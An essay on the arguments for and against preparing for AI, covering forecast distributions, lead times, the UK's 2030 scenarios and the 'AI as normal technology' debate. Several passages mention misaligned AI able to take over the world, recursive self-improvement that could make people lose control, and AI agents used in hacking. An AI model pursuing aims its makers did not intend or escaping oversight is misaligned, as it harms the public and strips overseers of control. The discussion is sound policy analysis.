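# Two opposite arguments for not preparing for AI, and what early preparation looks like

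## What preparing for AI means, and how wide the forecasts are

Preparing for artificial intelligence (AI) means putting money, trained staff, research, legal powers, or technical protection in place before AI causes harm or disruption. For example, a government might hire people who can test new models for dangerous abilities, or draft an unemployment scheme to use if many office jobs vanished at once. People disagree about how much of this to do and how soon. Some think societies will adapt to AI as they go along, as they did with earlier technologies, so it needs no special preparation. Others think AI is so unlike anything before it that nobody could know what to prepare. These opposite views lead to much the same advice, which is to do little for now. A third view is that it is possible to prepare sensibly without settling on a forecast.

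Preparation overlaps with regulation, which sets binding rules on what companies and users may do. A law that lets an agency halt a dangerous project, should one ever appear, is both. A rule that responds to a harm already under way is only regulation, while most preparation, such as training staff or securing a hospital's computers, restricts no one. So opposing AI regulation is not in itself a reason to oppose preparing for AI.

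Preparation also differs from prediction, which is a belief about what will happen and when. Preparing for an event means acting to reduce the harm if it happens. Cities, for example, keep fire brigades without predicting which building will burn.

### Two arguments and the premise they share

The argument from precedent, written out in steps, goes like this:

1. Societies adapted to earlier technologies without special preparation, and corrected the harms as they appeared.
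2. That record supports a confident forecast that AI will follow the same course, and nothing supports a confident forecast that it will depart from it.
3. Special preparation makes sense only for what one can forecast with confidence.
4. So AI calls for no special preparation.

The argument from lack of precedent goes like this:

1. Nothing like advanced AI has happened before.
2. Without past cases to go on, nobody can forecast with confidence what advanced AI will do, or when.
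3. Special preparation makes sense only for what one can forecast with confidence.
4. So special preparation for AI is pointless, or at least premature.

The two camps disagree about whether AI is like past technologies. Both arguments include premise 3, though the people who make them rarely state it.

Both arguments have versions that don't need premise 3. A defender of precedent can say that special preparation would cost more than the harm it prevents. Someone impressed by the lack of precedent can say that a measure chosen in ignorance may well make matters worse. Both claims need evidence of their own. But the short versions, which go from "it will be fine" or "nobody knows" straight to "so leave it alone", need premise 3 to connect the state of knowledge to the advice.

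The premise is also ambiguous. "Forecast with confidence" could mean being confident that an event will happen by some date, or being confident that it has a real chance of happening. People who buy fire insurance are confident that a fire has a real chance of happening, but far from confident that one will. How much the two meanings differ for AI depends on the forecasts.

### Distributions and lead time

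Careful forecasters rarely give a single date for an event. They give a probability distribution, which divides a total of 100% among the years in which the event might happen. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, so the forecaster still sees a one-in-five chance that the event will fall outside it.

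The other quantity that matters is lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it ready to use. Write *L* for the lead time and *T* for the time from the decision to the event. The measure can work only if *L* is less than *T*. If the event comes first, the measure fails, however good its design. The chance of failing in this way is the share of the forecaster's distribution that lies before *L*. For a measure worth *V* if ready and nothing if late, the expected worth is therefore

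*V* × (1 − probability that the event comes before *L* has passed).

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of writing a book about AI. A book takes about five years to go from first plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have had with unlimited time.

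The formula is a simplification, since a half-trained team of inspectors is of some use and AI's effects may arrive in stages over several years. But it does show how delay matters, because a government that spends *W* years deciding needs *W* + *L* to be less than *T*. Whether what it learns in those years justifies the delay is a separate calculation.

### How wide the forecasts are

Forecasts of AI differ partly because they are about different events. Ord's Forethought essay examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the best-known people who expect advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo forecast when an AI system would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some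 point after 2050. Ord also grouped the probabilities by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later.

The public associates this forecaster with a single year, but the forecast spreads the probability over many. On these numbers, a measure that becomes ready in January 2029, when the current term ends, has a 28% chance of coming too late. For one that takes until January 2033, the chance is 63%. One that takes until January 2037 still has about a one-in-four chance of being ready in time.

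Ord's own distribution is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He is also forecasting a different event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued aims its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The second condition requires a change in the world as well as a capable system, which may explain part of the gap between 2030 and 2038.

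Forecasts can vary widely depending on what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the US research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers that shows this. The researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, it was 2116, 69 years later. The first date had moved by 13 years since the previous year's survey, and the second by 48. Even when the definition stays the same, the wording of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Central estimates from prediction markets, and from models that extrapolate from computing power, fall in the 2030s.

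Sarma and colleagues judge the methods for forecasting AI immature. Few AI forecasts have come due, so it is hard to check how often events that a forecaster calls 70% likely actually happen. The tests that measure AI progress also often stop being informative within two years of release. Sarma and colleagues find that differences in definitions explain only some of the disagreement between forecasters. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

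Past forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, though the record is only partial. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated it, as did the general public and, to a lesser extent, AI experts. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions with a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September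 2026 and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

That record does not justify always predicting earlier dates. Most of the same forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and they were right. The errors were about what AI can do, while most preparation is for AI's effects on the wider world.

### Whether the range narrowed in 2026

The best-documented series of forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Much of it concerns when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone falls well short of transformative AI. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August the group reported slightly earlier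 dates again and somewhat more confidence. The range was still wide for one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, who put 60% on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving 20% for later.

A larger jump came in November, when METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported on three months spent inside the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% under the most aggressive version of their August model. All of them now think that 2027 will probably bring a superhuman AI researcher,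 meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Others also changed their forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) went from expecting superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" to expecting AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

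Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became more doubtful of the conclusions others were drawing from them. METR measured the automation of AI research. It is a separate question whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that excels at everything, and people with long timelines have always seen the obstacle there, for instance in gathering data from fields outside AI. Tadepalli also questions how much of the speed-up AI caused. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments at the same time, and METR did not rule that out as a cause. Tadepalli had earlier explained the speed-up by assuming that AI made each researcher seven times faster. If so, Anthropic should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Answers that OpenAI collected from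 its own researchers imply a factor nearer 1.3.

So the range of forecasts has narrowed for one event and hardly at all for the rest. Several forecasters now expect AI research to be automated in about the next two years, but they were all reacting to the same report about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Tadepalli's first objection still stands for AI that surpasses experts across the board, because METR's evidence does not bear on that step. Even Lifland and colleagues assign a probability of between 35% and 65% to 2028 or later. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a forecast of what will actually happen should put more weight on late dates.

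The median forecast has moved much more than the range of forecasts has narrowed, and it has moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 until January 2025 and 2028 a month later, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It had reached 2030 by the time Ord wrote, but the news of November 2026 then led the group to move its dates earlier. A planner who relied entirely on the current median would have had to redo the plan several times in two years.

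### Deep uncertainty and the UK scenarios

An insurer who covers a thousand houses against fire faces risk in the technical sense. The insurer does not know which houses will burn, but past fires give a probability that other insurers would accept. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would yield them. Anyone can still write down a distribution, as Ord and Kokotajlo did, but there is no shared method that would lead informed people to the same one. The arrival of transformative AI fits that description. METR's report was unusually good new evidence, yet careful readers disagreed more about superintelligence in 2027 after reading it.

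The British government has responded to the wide range of forecasts by describing possible futures without assigning them probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, describes five futures for officials to test their policies against. The office built them from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

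| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Work and the economy | Harms and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little growth; job losses in certain sectors and roles | Security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Modest growth; considerable job losses | Security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Boom; many new roles | International standards keep systems mostly secure |
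| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses; profits go largely overseas | People drop out of the loop for most tasks |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Substantial growth; widespread job losses | Misaligned systems pose severe risks; developers race and neglect safety |

GO-Science gives no likelihood for any of the five scenarios and says that they are not predictions. The real future may mix them or move from one to another. The scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. AI is about equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but the harm differs greatly, so people could agree on when AI will reach some level of capability and still not know how much damage to prepare for.

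Without probabilities for the scenarios, nobody can compute the chance that a measure will come too late, but the government can still compare how long a measure takes to build with when the risks would arrive. All five scenarios describe the world in 2030, so a measure that the government chose in June 2026 and that takes five years to build would not be ready in any of them. The country might barely notice in Slow Burn, but in Take-Off the severe risks would already be present while the measure was still a year or more from ready.

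## The case that AI will go as earlier technologies went

People who expect something like Slow Burn can point to a good deal of history. Railways, electricity, cars and the internet all changed how people lived, and all did harm, but societies survived them and mostly ended up richer. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) lists what usually happens along the way. Investors inflate a bubble, or a company like Standard Oil grows so powerful that the government has to step in. Some jobs disappear and others replace them, as when engines took over farm work. Safety is poor until regulation catches up, as it did in American meatpacking and coal mining. Attackers and defenders both adopt the new tools and eventually reach a new balance, as virus writers and antivirus firms did.

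Thompson is summarising *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to bring large changes, but in the same way and at roughly the same pace as earlier technologies did.

### Wrong alarms and what they cost

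Confident warnings about AI have failed before. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, compare this with a projection that radiology will grow for decades. Many people also warned that AI was about to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor looked back in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. But they also mention that AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed, surprised most observers. Anyone can pick examples of failed warnings or of surprises, so a few failed warnings are weak evidence that warnings usually fail.

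Alarm about a technology can itself do harm. The US government once treated encryption software as a danger because criminals could use it to hide from the police. It restricted exports, proposed giving the authorities guaranteed access to encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) tell this story in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* to warn against restricting a technology because of harms that nobody has yet seen.

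Nuclear power is the more damaging example. Accidents hurt people near the plant, and in many countries the fear of them produced a backlash that, in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, badly stunted the industry. Their critics at the AI Futures Project agree that the backlash did harm, because the plants that countries didn't build would have made climate change easier to deal with. Fewer accidents would have given people less to fear, so the backlash isn't evidence that less preparation would have been better.

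### Four stages, each with a speed limit

The essay centers on a causal chain from a new AI method to a change in society. Narayanan's slides divide the chain into four stages, and something different slows each one.

| Stage | Example from programming | What slows it | Where progress shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmark scores |
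| Products | An AI code editor | Making a capable system reliable | Trials with working professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps | Learning to use the product; safety concerns | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms | Economic statistics |

The gap between methods and products is largely a gap in reliability. If an AI agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can hand it those tasks, but if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, the company has to check everything. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported his team's tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

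Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations have good reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

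Adoption also looks slower when measured in hours instead of people. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Adaptation takes longest, and the historical evidence is strongest on this point. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with electricity and gained little. The gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently. Working this out took about 40 years from the opening of Edison's first power station.

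The stages also feed back into one another, because developers learn what to fix from people using the product. For self-driving cars, this process took more than two decades because developers could not responsibly let the cars learn from crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects will take decades to unfold even if the methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Electricity is an imperfect precedent for the pace of AI adoption, because factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild, while a new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. In their 2025 guide, the authors concede that they had been too quick to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving faster than earlier technologies. They think instant release has removed one bottleneck and probably made diffusion slightly faster. The size of that effect is their judgement, and the history of electrification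 can't settle it, because factory owners never received motors instantly and for free.

### The authors want governments to prepare

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. The central policy in their essay is resilience, the capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. They want governments to fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts, build early warning systems, require reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help whatever AI turns out to do.

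The 2026 essay goes further, calling for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of synthetic biology orders. It warns that none of this will happen without investment and planning. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments must either invest heavily in resilience or later be forced into harsher, less effective measures. They blame the neglect so far mainly on governments' struggle to carry out ordinary policy.

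They oppose restricting who can have powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, so they expect controls to become increasingly intrusive and people to get around them anyway.

So readers who take the essay as a reason to leave AI alone are drawing their own conclusion. The argument from precedent also needs a confident forecast, which the essay doesn't make. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities. In the 2025 guide they call AI's social effects three to five years out "anyone's guess", even for AI that already exists.

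### Does a record of adapting show that preparation is unnecessary?

Societies did adapt to earlier technologies, but in many cases only after harm had occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples include steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. In each of these industries, companies competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Computer viruses are a more recent case. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could knock the biggest shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that earlier government action would have reduced the damage.

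People can learn from harm only if they survive it, can tell what caused it and have time to respond before it happens again. Car crashes meet all these conditions. The cause is harder to identify with social media, because researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to people. Regulators have also been slow to act. People might not survive the release of a dangerous pathogen.

Societies also needed special preparation for some earlier technologies. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Anyone who cites nuclear technology as one that turned out all right has to take those efforts into account.

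The argument also rests on few cases. Suppose there have been 20 technologies as sweeping as electricity and none ended in catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(*n* + 2) for the next case after *n* cases without it. With *n* = 20, that is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The formula assumes no prior knowledge of the risk, so 4.5% is not an estimate for AI. But 20 good outcomes are too few to rule out a risk of a few per cent, which would be far too high to ignore.

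Survivorship bias makes the record look even better. If an earlier technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors always see a history without human extinction, whether the risk was one in a million or one in three. This bias is weaker for disasters that leave plenty of people alive to record them, and the history of technology contains many such disasters.

Even when people know that a disaster nearly happened, they may draw the wrong lesson. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, reports two studies of this. A near miss here is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. In one study, participants decided whether to buy flood insurance, and those who had information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy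 it. This held for both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In the other study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the near-miss information had a strong effect even when the stated probability of damage was varied.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), by the same three researchers, found that the effect depends on how people see the near miss. People took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. The participants were individuals making choices about imagined situations, and a government with records and expert advisers might do better. Still, people usually shorten the argument from precedent to "we were fine last time," and the experiments are a reason to ask how close last time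 came to disaster.

### Inventions or species

All of this assumes that inventions are the right cases to count. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of past cases, called a reference class, and the choice of class can decide the answer. The notes to *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, an October 2026 interview with Narayanan on *The Ezra Klein Show*, describe two possibilities. AI might be close enough to past revolutionary technologies that they offer a road map, or it might be more like an alien mind or a new species.

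Humans have never lost control of the world to an invention, so the base rate is zero if AI is compared with earlier inventions. The rate is much worse if AI is compared with the arrival of a more capable species. Many large animals and every other human species died out as modern humans spread.

AI fits neither class well. Evolution shaped animals to survive and breed, whereas people build AI systems, choose what to train them for and can withdraw them from sale. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people owe their power more to tools and knowledge than to their brains, which have hardly changed since prehistory. They expect people who use AI to keep pace with it. But AI also differs from earlier inventions. Thompson points out that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. No earlier invention could pursue a goal or work on its own successor.

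Someone who can't decide between the classes has to give each some weight. Take invented numbers. A person is 90% sure that AI belongs with inventions, where they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, but they would put it at 30% if AI belongs with new species. Their overall figure should be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.1%.

For people who think AI probably belongs with earlier technologies, nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that it doesn't. The risk would be negligible only if they were almost certain that it does. The history of inventions can't make them that certain, because they are unsure whether AI belongs in that history.

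Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI risk has no useful reference class. They use this to argue against people who quote probabilities of catastrophe, and tell policymakers not to base policy on such numbers. But the argument applies equally to anyone who cites past technologies to show that the probability is low. The essay uses history to predict how organisations adopt new tools, a subject with plenty of past cases.

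### The AI Futures Project's replies

The best-known reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It mainly objects to the four stages because Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious adopters such as hospitals, when the boldest adopters will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, regardless of what their hospitals had approved, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

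In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that relying on such figures confuses having a tool with changing how one works. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors use AI, but that use included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

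That is a good answer about doctors, but it is much weaker for the three adopters that matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario: AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are better than anyone at using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave the military out of their analysis.

The two sides also disagree about whether the outside world will always slow AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will, since AI has to learn from real use and a new drug still needs 10 to 15 years of trials. The AI Futures Project replies that self-driving cars took decades because AI learns so little from each example, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It thinks AI's learning could improve. Better learning would not shorten a drug trial, though, so the reply applies to only some of the limits.

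Much therefore depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that even this would fit the historical pattern. The 2025 guide is more cautious, with a footnote saying that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity of that kind. He still argued that automating AI research would not by itself produce superintelligence or put everyone out of work. But the condition matters more after METR's November report of faster progress inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full self-improvement could increase the risk of people losing control.

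Another dispute is about how to treat a risk that may turn out to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in this sense, and compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until astronomers took more measurements. They say nuclear war is different because more observation would not settle whether it will happen. The AI Futures Project sees no clear distinction between the two kinds of risk, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. It notes that some people in early 2020 treated a coronavirus pandemic as too speculative to act on, and argues that being very unsure about a danger does not justify acting as if one were sure of being safe. This objection is stronger against the argument from precedent than against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect their defences against misuse to protect against misaligned AI too.

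Narayanan and Kapoor decline to plan for AI far beyond today's. At the start of the industrial revolution, they say, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers. The AI Futures Project answers that people constantly wish their predecessors had acted decades earlier, for example on antibiotic resistance or the housing shortage. It still counts Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", because both sides want transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

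### Slow diffusion does not slow an attacker

In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan make separate arguments about jobs and misuse. They argue that AI will change employment slowly because firms must reorganise before they can use it well. Criminals have no firm to reorganise, so the essay's optimism about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

They have some evidence that AI can help defenders. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than any person could. Anyone can download these tools, but defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they are testing. They still expect trouble for schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which have few people to run such tools, and they do not think the transition to AI will be smooth by default. So someone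 who accepts everything they say about the economy still has no reason to expect the harm from misuse to be slow and correctable.

### The record to late 2026

AI's effects on the economy have so far been much like those of earlier technologies. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' jobs and wages were still rising. In July, Narayanan added that the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable, although AI had nearly matched them almost a decade earlier. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) still described people's use of generative AI as normal to the point of boring.

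Programming is the hardest test of this argument, because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Narayanan explains that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job, and that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result take as long as ever.

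Mathematics has gone differently. In July Narayanan said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Proofs suit AI unusually well, since a computer can verify them and organisations don't have to change how they work to use them, but AI's abilities in mathematics can no longer be called narrow.

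Computer security has also moved fast. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. In November *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recorded another weekly rise in cyber incidents, though most of the organisations involved denied being attacked and blamed overloaded systems or rushed repairs.

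This is roughly the pattern the four stages predict, with fast progress in methods and slow change in the economy. It is weaker evidence against the AI Futures Project than it looks, because most people who expected rapid AI progress did not expect mass unemployment by 2026 either. Suppose the chance of a calm labour market by now was 95% under the "normal" view and 80% under the rival view. Someone who started at 50% on each should move only to about 54% in favour of "normal". Employment figures will distinguish the two views much better in a few years, if AI can do most office work by then and offices still haven't changed.

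Defenders can't wait for that evidence, because attackers already have AI tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In that respect AI is going as earlier technologies went, and a hospital with unpatched computers should patch them now.

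## The case that too little is known to prepare usefully

History can also support the opposite argument, because people who lived through the arrival of earlier technologies mostly had no idea what was coming. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point in a March 2023 blog post, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Nobody who watched the first printing presses foresaw the scientific revolution, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era had much idea where it would lead. People can predict the short-term effects of radical technologies, though imperfectly, but Cowen thinks nobody can predict even the medium-term effects, including the people who build AI and those who warn about it.

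Cowen therefore declines to argue about extinction on the terms of those who predict it. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments for doom, because destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated future that avoids it. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about an open future, whether or not the pessimism is justified.

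Cowen thinks "we should take the plunge" with AI. Americans have enjoyed a long calm, with their country dominant and technology changing slowly, but Cowen argues that this calm is ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" is not an option. The remaining question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. AI could make intelligence widely available, help with other threats to humanity and prolong American leadership. A pause could let China take the lead, and Cowen sees no prospect of an international agreement. In a May 2023 interview, EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen added that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. Cowen still supported research on how to keep AI from being misaligned, and funded some of it.

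### Probabilities with nothing behind them

Cowen mostly asserts that nobody can put useful odds on an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argued the point at length in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count past cases, which they rule out because there is no reference class of similar events. Another is to deduce the number from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen, but there is no comparable model for AI.

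That leaves personal judgement backed by a good track record, but such judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with strong records on other subjects, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph.

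Track records can't settle who is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports it too, but never goes below 1%, and so turns a one-in-a-million risk into a 1% risk. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and write ε for the 1% floor. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events, and even there their scores differ slightly. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of marking forecasts, the average gap over all events is of order ε². Random variation in the scores will hide a gap that small until the number of forecasts reaches the order of

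1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million.

Under the Brier score, another standard method, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. So a forecaster with an excellent record on elections and wars can still overstate the probability of rare disasters ten-thousandfold without anyone being able to tell.

This is a strong argument against trusting any of the numbers, but it gives no reason to think the low ones are closer to the truth. If a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the true risk is 5%, no track record will expose that error either, since nobody would be left to check the forecast after an extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low because, in their view, people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people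 can reject.

That argument is about coercion, so it counts against banning downloadable models but has little bearing on hiring model testers. The essay doesn't call for governments to do nothing, though it does say that restricting AI would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies raise it.

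### Rules that aged badly

Ignorance matters more when early mistakes are hard to undo, and lawyers who want governments to hold back say that they are. Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, starts from what the economist Friedrich Hayek called the knowledge problem. To regulate self-driving cars well, lawmakers would have to understand the sensors and software and know how much risk people in each town will accept for convenience. Nobody has all that knowledge, and people often don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson doubts that lawmakers can write wise laws on generative AI when scientists have studied alcohol for at least a century and still dispute whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health. Once a legislature has turned its guess into law, the law punishes anyone who tries something different.

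The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an example of what can go wrong. In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape, which for the first time let ordinary people make perfect copies of music, and copies of those copies. This alarmed the record industry. Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a lock against copying copies, and to pay 2% of each machine's price into a fund for musicians and music companies. In exchange, consumers could copy music for their own use. As Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) recounts, the Act covered only machines whose main purpose was recording music. People used computers instead, with blank discs that cost far less than those carrying a levy. When the record industry tried to bring MP3 players under the Act, a federal appeals court refused. The fund held more than $5 million in 2000 and was empty by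 2015.

The Act is weaker evidence of unforeseeable change than it first appears. Technologists already knew in 1992 that any machine that handles data can handle music, and Authors Alliance blames Congress for not doing enough research. Mass digital copying did arrive within a decade, roughly as Congress thought it might, but it came through computers and file sharing rather than the one kind of machine the law covered, so the law was useless. By contrast, Congress spent decades consulting experts before it passed the Copyright Act of 1976, which Authors Alliance thinks anticipated later technology remarkably well.

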